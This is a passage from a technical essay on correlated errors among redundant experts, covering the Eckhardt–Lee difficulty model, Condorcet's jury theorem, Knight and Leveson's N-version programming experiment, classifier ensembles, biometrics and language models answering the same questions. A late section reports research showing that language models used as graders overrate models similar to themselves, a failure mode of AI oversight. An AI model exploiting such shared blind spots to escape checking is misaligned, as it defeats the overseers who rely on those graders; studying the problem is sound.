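A majority vote can still be right on a hard input. The experts' failures on a fixed input x are independent, so the share of experts who fail approaches θ(x) as their number grows. If θ(x) is 0.4, the majority of a large enough group will be right. If θ(x) is 0.6, the input is misleading, and the majority is more likely to be wrong in a larger group.

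Eckhardt and Lee show that, as experts are added, the majority's error rate over all inputs tends to the share of inputs with θ above one half, plus half the share with θ exactly one half. If θ is above one half for a fifth of inputs and below one half for the rest, the error rate tends to 20%.

The table compares three invented populations. In each, a single expert is wrong 20% of the time. In the "equal" population, θ is 0.2 on every input. In the "hard" population, θ is 0 on half of the inputs and 0.4 on the other half. In the "misleading" population, θ is 0.1 on four fifths of the inputs and 0.6 on the remaining fifth.

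| Number of experts | Majority error, equal | Majority error, hard | Majority error, misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 17.6% | 15.2% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 15.9% | 14.3% |
| 11 | 1.2% | 12.3% | 15.1% |
| 101 | Practically 0 | 1.1% | 19.6% |
| Limit | 0 | 0 | 20% |

In both the hard and the misleading populations, two experts are wrong together on 8% of inputs and their errors correlate at 0.25. The populations cannot be distinguished by any statistic about pairs of experts, only by how many experts fail on each input. Yet a vote among many experts is nearly perfect in the hard population and no better than a single expert in the misleading one. With three or five experts, the vote is more accurate in the misleading population, where it is best with five and gets worse as more are added. Eckhardt and Lee also found populations in which the failure rate rises once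 the number of versions exceeds an optimum.

These calculations count a vote as lost when more than half of the experts are wrong, which is exact for yes/no questions. When there are many possible answers, the correct one can receive the most votes even if 60% of experts are wrong, provided their wrong answers are spread across different options.

Political philosophers have reached the same result through Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. According to the theorem, if voters are independent and each is right more than half the time on a yes/no question, the majority is more likely to be right in larger groups, and its chance of being right tends to 100% as the group grows. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, argue that voters are typically not independent even if they never influence one another. Economists who must say whether a recession is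 coming may all read the same misleading data, rely on the same mistaken theory, or have headaches from the same weather.

Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore assume only that voters are independent given the problem, which includes the true answer and every common cause of the votes. This is like Eckhardt and Lee's independence on a fixed input. Their assumption holds much more fixed than the rule for multiplying odds does.

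These models also define competence differently: a voter is competent if their chance of being right on a problem is 60% at least as often as it is 40%, and likewise for any two chances equally far above and below one half. Majority votes of larger groups then do at least as well as those of smaller groups, but they remain fallible if some problems are misleading. If 80% of problems are easy and most voters get the other 20% wrong, the majority's accuracy tends to 80% as the group grows. Eckhardt and Lee had used the same condition in 1985 to guarantee that a majority vote does at least as well on average as a single program. The misleading population in the table violates this condition, because θ is sometimes 0.6 and never 0.4.

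A large group can be unreliable even when each voter is right more than half the time on average. In another of Dietrich and Spiekermann's examples, voters are right 99% of the time on half of the problems and 49% of the time on the other half. A single voter is right 74% of the time overall, but a very large group is right only about half the time, because it gets almost every problem of the second kind wrong.

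The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes this as a tension between independence and competence. Independence is plausible only if one holds many facts fixed, ideally all the common causes of the votes. But most voters will almost inevitably go wrong in some of these detailed circumstances, so it is no longer plausible that voters do better than chance in all of them.

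### What the models leave unknown

These results are averages over possible experts, and two particular experts can be far from the average. In the example with five inputs, the teams have a 42% chance of writing two programs that never fail together and a 36% chance of writing two that fail together at a rate of 0.0085, more than twice the average of 0.0037. No pair has a joint failure rate equal to the average. The covariance formula still holds for two known programs if one sets each program's difficulty to 1 on the inputs where it fails and 0 elsewhere. Their covariance can be negative even if both programs came from the same population.

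Engineers can also seldom estimate θ, because estimating it for even one input takes many independently written programs, and a real project usually has only two or three. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, call the model essentially conceptual for this reason. Its assumptions imply that varying difficulty makes failures dependent on average, but an engineer can't determine from the model how dependent they are in a new system.

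Experts can become more accurate and also more dependent. Popov and Littlewood point out that testing can increase or decrease the variation in difficulty, even if it finds and repairs faults perfectly. Suppose θ is 0.02 on 90% of inputs and 0.2 on the other 10%. A program then fails on 3.8% of inputs, and two fail together on 0.44%. If testing removes every failure on the easier inputs but none on the harder ones, the single failure rate falls to 2% while the joint rate falls only to 0.40%, so the error correlation rises from 0.08 to 0.18.

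Partial knowledge of difficulty can be useful. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2004), in *The impact of ‘difficulty’ variation on the probability of coincident failure*, studied a reactor protection system with software in only one of its two channels. Engineers had sorted the demands into fewer than 20 types and could estimate how often the hardware failed on each. For the software they had only an overall failure rate. If the hardware channel failed at the same rate on every type, its failures would be independent of the software's, however much the software's failure rate varied.

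If the hardware's failure rate varies between types of demand, the worst case is that the software's failures are concentrated on the types that are hardest for the hardware. Suppose the hardware fails on 5% of one type, which makes up 2% of demands, and on 0.1% of all the others, while the software fails on one demand in a thousand. If every software failure falls on the hardest type, the hardware and software both fail on 5 demands in 100,000. Multiplying their overall failure rates would give only about 2 in a million. Even the higher figure is a safe upper limit only if the hardware and software fail independently within each type of demand.

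## Experiments with independently written programs

Eckhardt and Lee's model implies that separately written programs will fail together more often than independence predicts, but it does not predict how much more often. Measuring this requires many programs for the same job and a reliable way to check their answers. Knight and Leveson (1986) ran the best-known experiment of this kind, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They gave every program the same inputs, so they tested whether working separately makes errors independent, not whether using different features does.

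### Twenty-seven programs for one job

Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine of the programs and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote eighteen, all from the same specification for part of a hypothetical anti-missile system. Each program receives up to 100 points that represent radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor. To decide, it checks fifteen conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Its output, including intermediate results, is 241 yes/no values, and Knight and Leveson recorded a failure if any of them was wrong.

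Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the project with each other and answered questions by email, so that nobody picked up hints in conversation. Each finished program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them. They then ran the programs on a million more random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already gone through several million tests.

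The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, only about 127 tests would be expected to have more than one failure. The test statistic was 100.51, well above the 2.33 needed to reject independence with 99% confidence.

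According to the published counts, when a randomly chosen program fails on an input, another program also fails on it about 1.8% of the time, which is 26 times the average failure rate. The correlation between errors is still only about 0.02 because failures are rare.

Programs from different universities also failed together. One Virginia program failed on 71 tests, and two Californian programs also failed on all of them. Another Virginia program and a Californian one failed together on 325 tests, when about two would be expected if their failures were independent. Many other pairs never failed together.

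### Shared mistakes and shared failures

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, about half of which involved more than one program. They explain two of the shared faults in detail.

Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles. This would have made no difference in exact arithmetic, but the programs compared numbers with limited precision. Near 0 and 180 degrees, a cosine barely changes as the angle changes, so two different angles can have cosines that are equal at that precision. This mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but it made more than one program fail on the same test only eight times.

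The other fault was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by choosing one point and measuring the angle between the directions to the other two. The points are in line if the angle is 0 degrees, or 180 degrees when the chosen point lies between the others. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This omission made one program fail 37 tests and another fail 231, including the same 37.

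The same mistake can therefore cause almost no joint failures or a complete overlap. Different mistakes can also cause joint failures. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990) reports that many of the faults behind joint failures seemed unrelated, and some were in completely different parts of the programs. Knight and Leveson eventually concluded that the faults were connected by what the programs had to compute for a particular input. It would have been hard to predict which programs failed together by comparing only their code, just as comparing only features can miss shared errors.

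### Why the failures coincided

Knight and Leveson's first explanation is that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. When they asked the programmers which parts had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar. A second explanation is that compilers and tests catch one person's slips more easily than common misconceptions, so the remaining faults are disproportionately shared ones. Both explanations could be true, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

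They also considered whether flaws in the specification had misled everyone, but thought this unlikely because they had rewritten it after an earlier experiment exposed ambiguities. The two faults above also came from misunderstanding numerical precision and geometry, rather than from unclear instructions. A shared education at one university can't explain failures that programs from both universities had in common. Experience didn't prevent these failures either, since the programmer with the most experience of real-time systems made several of the same mistakes as others.

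### The critics and the reply

Most of the criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), an early advocate of running several versions of a program together, and from three of his former students. Knight and Leveson quote and answer these objections.

The critics argued that a more disciplined development process would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed far less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. In one of those experiments, programs failed on 27% of inputs on average, although Knight and Leveson conceded that the inputs may have been chosen for difficulty. They also cited a study by Shimeall and Leveson in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused joint failures. A better process might still reduce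 dependence, but nobody had yet run a controlled comparison.

The critics also pointed to a UCLA experiment with six programs in six languages. Only one of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical to a fault in another program. Knight and Leveson answered that the result of a vote depends on whether programs fail on the same inputs, and that the published work on the UCLA experiment contained no test of this. Their own data support this answer, since some identical faults rarely caused failures on the same inputs, while some unrelated faults did cause such failures.

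Another objection was that two wrong programs can't mislead a voter if they give different wrong answers. Knight and Leveson replied that a system without a majority has still failed to do its job. That isn't true of the Airbus A310's slat and flap controls, where detecting a disagreement between two programs is enough because backup procedures allow a safe landing. But the objection hardly affects Knight and Leveson's results, which stayed the same when they repeated the vote separately for each of the 241 values, as the critics had suggested. Each value is yes or no, so two programs that get the same value wrong must give the same wrong answer, and they outvote a correct third program.

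Finally, the critics said that a six-page specification left little room for diversity. Knight and Leveson replied that UCLA's 64-page specification left less room, because it dictated the algorithms.

A later NASA-sponsored experiment addresses part of the criticism about method. Eckhardt, Caglayan, Knight and colleagues (1991), in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, studied twenty versions of an aerospace application that sixty programmers at four universities had developed and certified. According to Knight and Leveson's reply, the development method was close to UCLA's, and one of the critics, John Kelly, took part. The programs again did not show independence.

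### What voting gained anyway

Majority voting can still improve reliability when programs' failures are dependent. When Knight and Leveson examined every possible group of three programs, voting was on average about ten times as reliable as a single program, according to a review by Littlewood and colleagues. *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) gives the exact averages, which show a 19-fold improvement. It also calculates the gains in the NASA experiment, where simulated sensor failures put the software in six different conditions.

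The last column of the table is an upper limit, calculated from the average failure rates. If three programs each fail independently at a rate p, at least two fail together at a rate of about 3p². Programs with unequal rates but the same average would fail together slightly less often.

| Programs | Failures per million, one program | Failures per million, three voting | Improvement | Most that independence would allow, three voting |
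|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson, all 27 | 698 | 37 | 19 times | 1.5 |
| Knight and Leveson, without the worst program | 354 | 32 | 11 times | 0.4 |
| NASA, condition with the smallest gain | 38 | 18 | 2 times | 0.004 |
| NASA, condition with the largest gain | 6,387 | 100 | 64 times | 122 |

A large part of the 19-fold gain came from outvoting one bad program, which caused about half of all failures and usually failed alone. In the NASA condition with the smallest gain, majority votes among three programs failed more than 4,000 times as often as they would have if the programs had failed independently. In the condition with the largest gain, the average shows no sign of excess joint failures, but it can't rule them out.

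The groups behind these averages also differed widely in reliability. Some groups of three programs in Knight and Leveson's data were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

Les Hatton argued in 1997 that three ordinary versions were a better investment than one excellent version, partly because he expected the advantage of voting to grow as programs improved. Littlewood and colleagues found some support for this expectation in Knight and Leveson's data when they removed the worst programs one at a time. But in the NASA data, the gain from voting tended to be smaller in conditions where single programs were more reliable. They concluded that predicting which pattern a new project will follow is very difficult, perhaps impossible.

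### What these experiments can't establish

Each experiment tested programs for a single problem, written mostly by students, and Knight and Leveson said their result might not extend to other programs. Experiments also can't show that extremely reliable programs fail independently, though they can show that moderately reliable ones fail dependently. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, imagine three programs that each fail once in 10,000 hours. If joint failures occur once in 100,000 hours, a year of testing will most likely reveal none. Someone who then assumes independence will calculate about three system failures in 100 million hours, which is less than 1/300 of the true rate.

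The results also don't transfer directly to experts with different features. Every program in Knight and Leveson's experiment received all the information it needed, so a better programmer could have avoided every joint failure. Experts with different features may fail together more often than these programs did if they lack information, as the two house valuers did, or less often if they find different inputs hard.

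### Programs written by language models

Language models have made it easy to produce many versions of a program. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with five coding agents, tools that let a language model write, run and correct code. They combined the agents with 23 models and three programming languages to make 69 attempts at implementing the original specification. Of these, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then run on a million random inputs.

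Twenty-seven of the programs never failed. Two or more failed together on 429 tests, compared with about 115 expected under independence. This looks like a smaller excess than in 1986, but a test that two programs failed counts the same as one that sixteen failed. The 21 programs that failed at least once form 210 pairs. In 121 of those pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs, which is possible only if sixteen programs had identical sets of failures. Identical failures occurred across different agents and across all three languages.

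The most common fault was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but if the points form an obtuse triangle, a smaller circle with the longest side as its diameter also contains them. Ron and colleagues attribute most errors to weaknesses in the specification. They found an ambiguity in two conditions about angles, but the circle fault looks more like a mistake in geometry. The models may have learned the same mistake from shared training data, which the researchers list as a possible confounder.

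Voting among three of these programs reduced the average number of failures per million from 387 to 131. If failures had been independent, the average would have fallen below one. Ron and colleagues call the reduction strong evidence that the method is useful, but one program caused more than half of the failures, and without it the average for a single program would have been 173. None of the programs written by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, failed on any test, so choosing the right agent would have worked better than voting among programs chosen at random.

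A second study covers many more problems, with fewer tests for each. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write programs for 224 programming-contest problems in five languages. They discarded programs that failed basic tests and left out problems too easy or too hard to reveal differences. For each pair of imperfect programs, they compared the number of shared failures with the number expected if each program's failures fell on random tests. For example, two programs that each fail four of ten tests would share 1.6 failures on average by chance, and sharing all four would be three standard deviations above that.

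On ordinary tests, the average pair's overlap was 2.04 standard deviations above the expected level, and about 66% of pairs showed a statistically significant excess. On edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size, the average rose to 3.39. Ambiguity is unlikely to explain much of the excess, because the problems had precise specifications and one correct behaviour. Differences in difficulty may explain part of it, since the baseline treats all tests in each category as equally difficult, which Nogueira and colleagues note as a limitation. Joint failures make a majority vote less reliable whether or not difficulty explains them.

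A single program passed every test on 88% of problems. Voting raised this to 90% with three programs and 91% with five, which was 43% and 44% of the gain that independent errors would have brought. When all the programs came from the same model, these shares were 27% and 24%. Mixing models helped much more than changing the programming language or the wording of the request.

Even programs that failed on different tests often shared an underlying mistake. On one problem, which asked how values on a grid were connected, 34 faulty programs had 16 different patterns of failure. Most of these programs relied on overall quantities such as the grid's dimensions and ignored how the values were arranged.

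Stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models, and the best-matched pair of models achieved 59% of the possible gain with three programs and 69% with five. But no combination beat the best single model, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS. Of its programs that had passed the basic tests, 98% were fully correct, while the most reliable mixed pair reached 97%.

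## Experiments with classifiers trained on different features

Experiments with trained classifiers test the LessWrong asker's assumption more directly than experiments with programs do. Several found nearly independent errors, which counts against the claim that some inputs are hard for every expert. But each of these experiments had something in its design that favoured independence.

### How error correlation limits the gain from averaging

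Tumer and Ghosh also worked out how much averaging reduces the added error rate, the part above the Bayes error, when the errors in classifiers' outputs are correlated. If N classifiers have errors with the same variance σ² and an average pairwise correlation of δ, the error of their average has variance

σ²/N + δσ²(N − 1)/N.

The first term is what remains when errors are independent, and the second comes from the covariances between pairs. The added error rate is proportional to this variance, so averaging multiplies it by

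(1 + δ(N − 1))/N.

Averaging five classifiers cuts the added error rate to 20% of its original value if the correlation δ is 0, to 36% if it is 0.2, and only to 84% if it is 0.8. As the number of classifiers N grows, this fraction approaches δ, so at a correlation of 0.8 even a thousand classifiers leave 80% of the added error. The formula also assumes unbiased classifiers, and averaging doesn't remove a bias they all share.

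### Two descriptions of the same sonar signals

Tumer and Ghosh tested this on sonar signals from four kinds of underwater object. They used two sets of features for each signal. One contained 25 numbers, including wavelet coefficients and spectral measurements, and the other contained 24, including reflection coefficients over short and long time windows. Both included some timing descriptors. They trained two types of neural network, multilayer perceptrons and radial basis function (RBF) networks, on 496 signals and tested them on 823 others.

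The first two rows of the table show the correlation between two training runs of the same type of network, and the other rows show the correlation between one network of each type.

| Networks | Error correlation | Error rate of single networks | Error rate of five averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| RBF, first feature set | 0.79 | 6.79% | 6.05% |
| RBF, second feature set | 0.77 | 10.94% | 10.43% |
| RBF and perceptron, first feature set | 0.38 | 6.79% and 7.47% | 6.11% |
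| RBF and perceptron, second feature set | 0.21 | 10.94% and 9.95% | 8.17% |
| Perceptrons, one per feature set | −0.06 | 7.47% and 9.95% | 4.63% |
| RBF, one per feature set | −0.21 | 6.79% and 10.94% | 3.40% |

Changing the features lowered the correlation more than changing the type of network did, and far more than retraining the same network. Five RBF networks spread over both feature sets made 44% fewer errors than five that all used the better set. With three networks on the first set and two on the second, the average correlation over all ten pairs is about 0.19. According to the formula, this should reduce the added error to 35% of its original value, which fits fairly well with the total error rate falling to 40% of the five networks' average.

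A lower correlation didn't always help. On the first feature set, mixing perceptrons with RBF networks halved the correlation but produced no gain over RBF networks alone, because the perceptrons were less accurate. When identifying glass from its chemical composition, five RBF networks had an error rate of 29.3%, while a mixture of the two types had 32.4%. Tumer and Ghosh mention that withholding parts of each input from a classifier can lower the correlation, but warn that such methods can also make each classifier less accurate and so cancel the gain.

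The sonar correlations also describe errors in the networks' outputs, not how often the networks misclassify the same signal. If the average is wrong whenever both kinds of RBF network are, both are wrong on the same signal at most about 3.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% if their misclassifications were independent. The published error rates are therefore compatible with a correlation between misclassifications of up to about 0.34, even though the table gives −0.21 for the output errors.

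### Employment records

The clearest case of nearly independent verdicts comes from *Algebraic Evaluation Theorems* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2024). Corrada-Emmanuel needed classifiers with independent errors to demonstrate a method for estimating experts' accuracy without knowing the true answers. He trained four small neural networks to predict whether a person had a job, using records from the 2018 American Community Survey. Each network had its own training records and its own three features. For example, one used marital status, citizenship and hearing difficulty, and another used military service, whether the person was native-born, and difficulty seeing.

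Corrada-Emmanuel then ran 4,000 tests, each on 20,000 records that the networks had not seen in training. He measured the covariance between two networks' errors separately for people with and without jobs, and found it was on the order of 0.01 throughout. Two identical classifiers that are right 60% of the time would have a covariance of 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24, so at that accuracy, a covariance of 0.01 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.04.

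He published the full counts for three of the networks in one test, with 18,000 people who had a job and 2,000 who did not. Within each group, the correlations between the networks' errors range from −0.02 to 0.04. The two least accurate networks were both wrong on 9.0% of all records, compared with the 8.9% expected if their errors had been independent.

Some of the features used by different networks were related. Citizenship overlaps with being native-born, and a third network used whether a person had any disability, which depends partly on the hearing and sight difficulties that the other two used. Low error correlation doesn't require unrelated features.

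But Corrada-Emmanuel had searched for a split that would give this result. There are 200,200 ways to divide thirteen features into four groups of three with one left over, and he tried about 100 at random before choosing one. Since he tested the networks on new records, the low covariance is unlikely to be a fluke of the sample, but it doesn't show what an arbitrary split would give. Training the networks on separate records also removed a source of shared mistakes that most sets of classifiers have.

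The networks were also weak. They were right about 65% of the time, and Corrada-Emmanuel says he wasn't trying to make them as accurate as possible. Independent errors are easier to achieve with weak classifiers. At the extreme, two classifiers that guess at random have independent errors on any data. He acknowledges that some problems may not allow even three classifiers with independent errors, and that users have to check this each time.

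Nearly independent errors also did little to improve a majority vote. In the test with published counts, a majority vote of the three networks was wrong on 15.0% of records, compared with 14.2% for the best single network. Calling everyone employed would have been wrong on only 10%. According to the same counts, calling a person jobless only when all three networks did would have been wrong on 8.6%. The networks did provide useful independent evidence, but a simple vote did not account for how rare joblessness was in the test.

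### Faces and voices

A split between features can also follow from the problem itself. A system that verifies identity can use the face, the voice or both. In *How Do Correlation and Variance of Base-Experts Affect Fusion in Biometric Authentication*, Poh and Bengio (2005) studied three face systems and two voice systems on recordings of 52 people. Each system scores how well a person matches their claimed identity. Poh and Bengio averaged the scores of every pair of systems under seven test protocols, for a total of 28 pairs that used the same trait and 42 that combined face and voice.

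They computed the correlations separately for genuine users and impostors, so these are within-class correlations. Pairs of systems that used the same trait had highly correlated scores, even when the systems came from different laboratories. Face and voice scores had correlations near zero, which is what people hope for when they use separate features.

Correlation was still a poor guide to how well a pair performed. Over all the pairs, the correlation between two systems' scores had only a weak relationship (0.38) with the error rate after averaging, because that rate also depends on how accurate each system is. Suppose we scale the scores so that genuine users and impostors are equally far apart on average for both systems. The less accurate system then has the more variable scores. Averaging beats the better system only if

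σ₂² < 3σ₁² − 2ρσ₁σ₂,

where σ₁² is the variance of the better system's scores, σ₂² is that of the worse system's, and ρ is the correlation between them. If the correlation is zero, the worse system's variance can be up to three times as large. If the correlation is 0.8, it can be only about 1.2 times as large. A good face system can therefore benefit from a fairly poor voice system, but a second face system has to be nearly as good as the first.

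Near-zero correlation between scores doesn't guarantee independent failures, as the worn banknotes example showed. A bad recording could make both the face score and the voice score erratic without pushing them in the same direction. Five of Poh and Bengio's seven protocols each use only one kind of recording (controlled, degraded or adverse), which removes much of the variation that could make both traits hard to recognize at once, whereas everyday use mixes good and bad recordings. I expect some dependence between failures wherever one device or one session supplies all the inputs, though Poh and Bengio's correlations don't measure how much.

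One response is to measure the quality of each input and give less weight to experts whose input is poor. *Fingerprint Image-Quality Estimation and its Application to Multialgorithm Verification* (2022) does this for fingerprints, using an automatic quality estimate to reweight the experts for each decision. This should work well when one expert has a clear input and another has a poor one. If every expert receives the same smudged fingerprint, reweighting helps only if some of them handle smudges better than others.

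### Models that share most of their features

Features often overlap in practice, because organisations build their models from the same public data. In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) trained eight models to predict house prices in California. The data have eight features, and each model left out a different one, so any two models shared six features. The numerical errors of every pair had a moderate to strong positive correlation.

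The correlations were strongest among four models trained without the age of the housing, the number of rooms, the population or the number of households. All four still used longitude, latitude and median income, the best predictors of price. Li and colleagues conclude that models make similar errors when they share highly predictive features.

That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of sharing features. Like the two house valuers, the models all miss whatever none of the features captures. For example, if all eight features together leave 16% of the variance in price unexplained, and removing one feature adds 4% that is unrelated to what the other models lose, the models' errors correlate at 0.8. The models also shared training data and an algorithm. When Li and colleagues gave models the same features but changed the algorithm, the errors of every pair were still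 positively correlated.

Changing the algorithm made more difference for images. On small photographs of common objects, two methods based on decision trees had strongly correlated errors, as did two convolutional networks, which detect patterns in neighbouring pixels. But the convolutional networks' errors correlated only weakly with those of the other methods, even though all the models used the same pixels. Li and colleagues trained these models on only 2,000 images and did not try to maximise their accuracy, so better models might show a different pattern.

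Like Tumer and Ghosh, and like Corrada-Emmanuel, Li and colleagues report correlations between errors but not between features. The feature correlations might not have explained much. *Learning Curves for Noisy Heterogeneous Feature-Subsampled Ridge Ensembles* (Ruben and Pehlevan, 2023) analyses linear predictors that each see part of a large set of equally correlated features. For two predictors that each see a different fifth of the features, with plentiful training data and no noise, its formulas give an error correlation of 0.75 if the answer depends only on differences between features, and −0.25 if it depends only on their average. These values are the same whether the features correlate at 0.1 or at 0.9.

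### Image classifiers of different design

Large image classifiers learn their own features from the pixels, so people sometimes hope that networks with different designs will make different mistakes. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, tested this with a measure they call error consistency. They count how often two experts are both right or both wrong on an image, and compare this with how often it would happen if their errors were independent:

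error consistency = (observed share − expected share) / (1 − expected share).

If two classifiers are each right on 75% of images and their errors are independent, they should both be right or both be wrong on 62.5% of images. If the actual figure is 85%, their error consistency is (85 − 62.5)/(100 − 62.5), or 0.6. When two classifiers are equally accurate, error consistency equals the correlation between their errors.

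Geirhos and colleagues compared sixteen networks with ten people. All the networks had learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The test images were line drawings, silhouettes, and pictures of one object with the texture of another. People saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose among sixteen categories, such as car, dog or chair.

On all three kinds of image, the networks' errors were more consistent with each other than people's errors were. CORnet-S, which other researchers had described as the best current model of part of the primate visual system, behaved much like a standard network. Changing the networks' design did little to make their errors independent of each other when they had learned from the same photographs.

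However, the consistency between the networks' errors and people's errors was close to zero on the line drawings and the altered textures. Some of these images were much harder than others for both people and networks, but the hard images were mostly different for each. This is evidence against a strong version of the LessWrong objector's claim, that an input is equally hard for every expert. The test images were deliberately unnatural, though. On ordinary photographs, people and networks were both right about 96% of the time, which leaves few errors to compare.

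Geirhos and colleagues interpret consistency above zero as a sign that two experts use similar strategies. It could also mean that some images are simply hard, since two classifiers with unrelated methods may both misclassify an ambiguous silhouette. But if the images alone were the problem, people should have had trouble with them too. For the line drawings and altered textures, the cause is more likely to be something the networks share, such as their training data.

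### When the answer key is wrong

Mislabelled inputs can look like hard ones. If someone has labelled a photograph of a wolf as a dog, all the classifiers that recognise the wolf count as wrong and appear to fail together.

Incorrect labels can seriously distort the measured error correlation between accurate classifiers. Suppose two classifiers make independent errors on 5% of images each, 4% of the labels are wrong, and there are so many categories that neither classifier's prediction ever matches an incorrect label. Each classifier then appears to be wrong on 8.8% of images, and both appear to be wrong on 4.2%. The measured error correlation is 0.43, although the true correlation is zero. It is therefore worth checking the labels of the images that all the classifiers got "wrong" before concluding that accurate classifiers fail together.

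Wrong labels create much less correlation between classifiers' errors when the classifiers make many mistakes of their own. The networks in Geirhos and colleagues' experiment were right on 54% of silhouettes on average. For two independent classifiers with that accuracy, wrong labels on 4% of images would produce a correlation of only about 0.04. Wrong labels should also make people and networks appear to fail together, because people would disagree with the labels too. Since the errors of people and networks had almost no consistency on the line drawings and altered textures, wrong labels probably explain little of the networks' shared errors on those images.

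## Measurements of language models answering the same questions

Companies build language models separately, so people often treat several models as independent experts, or use one model to check another. Researchers can test this assumption of independence because developers and universities publish many models' answers to the same exam questions, along with the correct answers.

### How often two wrong models agree

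Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed two collections of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. One has the answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions, most of them with ten options. The other has the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions with four options. For each pair of models, the researchers took the questions that both models got wrong and measured how often both chose the same wrong option. The average was 42% in the first collection and 60% in the second. Choosing at random among the wrong options would give 13% and 33%.

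Models agreed more often when they came from the same company, had the same base architecture, or were more accurate. In the four-option collection, two models of average accuracy from different companies chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. According to the regression, the figure rises to about 74% if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average. In the ten-option collection, it rises from 40% to 45% for models that share neither company nor architecture.

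Models from different companies can also be closely related. A Google model, text-unicorn, and a model from the company Writer, palmyra-x-v3, were both wrong on about 22% of the questions and gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two.

The chance figures of 13% and 33% assume that all wrong options are equally attractive, which is rarely true of exam questions. If three quarters of the models that err choose the same one of three wrong options, two erring models that choose independently will agree 59% of the time. Models with nothing in common except the question can therefore agree well over a third of the time when both err.

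Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 jobs, and rated 450 of the 1,800 résumé-job pairs themselves for comparison. For two models from different companies, the differences from the human ratings had an average correlation of about 0.65. Some of this correlation may come from the human ratings, because an unduly harsh human rating makes every model look too generous. If the models' own errors were independent and had the same variance as the errors in the human ratings, the measured correlation would still be 0.5.

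### Models as graders and recruiters

Shared wrong answers distort the results when one model grades another. Suppose a grader is right on 80% of four-option questions and marks a second model's answers correct when they match its own. The second model is right on 60%. If their errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, the two would agree on 51% of questions, so the grader would underestimate the second model. But if the second model misses every question the grader misses, and gives the same wrong answer on 60% of those, they agree on 72% of all questions, and the grader overestimates the second model by 12 percentage points.

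Kim and colleagues found this pattern in real answers. Graders tended to overestimate models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company, and to underestimate more accurate ones. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found a related bias when nine models graded free-text answers without seeing the correct ones. The graders gave higher marks to models whose answers resembled their own on a multiple-choice version of the questions. Differences in accuracy explained only part of this, since similarity and marks still had correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

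Employers that use similar models can all reject the same applicants. Kim and colleagues simulated firms that use language models to rank applicants for similar jobs and interview the top quarter. If 20 firms chose independently, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. If all the firms used one model, 75% would get none, because every firm would interview the same quarter.

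Kim and colleagues point out that this 20% isn't an error rate, because some applicants may suit none of the jobs. They also simulated a market in which each firm had one vacancy. When all firms used the same model, applicants who found work got jobs they liked better, because the favoured applicants had more offers to choose from, but the firms did worst. Firms hired the best-rated applicants most reliably when they used recent models from different companies, even though those models' ratings were more alike than those of models chosen at random.

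### How often models fail on the same questions

The 42% and 60% figures only cover questions that both models got wrong, so they don't show how often that happens.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured how often models get the same questions wrong. The table gives the number of questions that every model missed and the average correlation between two models' errors, with each answer scored only as right or wrong.

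| Questions | Models | Average error correlation | Missed by every model | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed mathematics, science and general knowledge | 15 | 0.46 | 16 of 480 | 92.3% |
| MMLU-Pro, hard multiple-choice questions | 15 | 0.38 | 6 of 200 | 85.0% |
| MATH-500, competition mathematics | 67 | 0.53 | 17 of 330 | 83.6% |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 0.27 | 5 of 63 | 82.5% |
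| GPQA-Diamond, multiple-choice science | 52 | 0.25 | 0 of 130 | 84.6% |

If two models are each wrong on 20% of questions and their errors have a correlation of 0.38, both are wrong on about 10% of questions, compared with 4% if their errors were independent. The average correlation doesn't show how often all the models fail on the same question. It was lower for programming than for the mixed questions, yet the share of problems that all the models failed was larger for programming. Few questions were missed by every model, so these percentages are uncertain.

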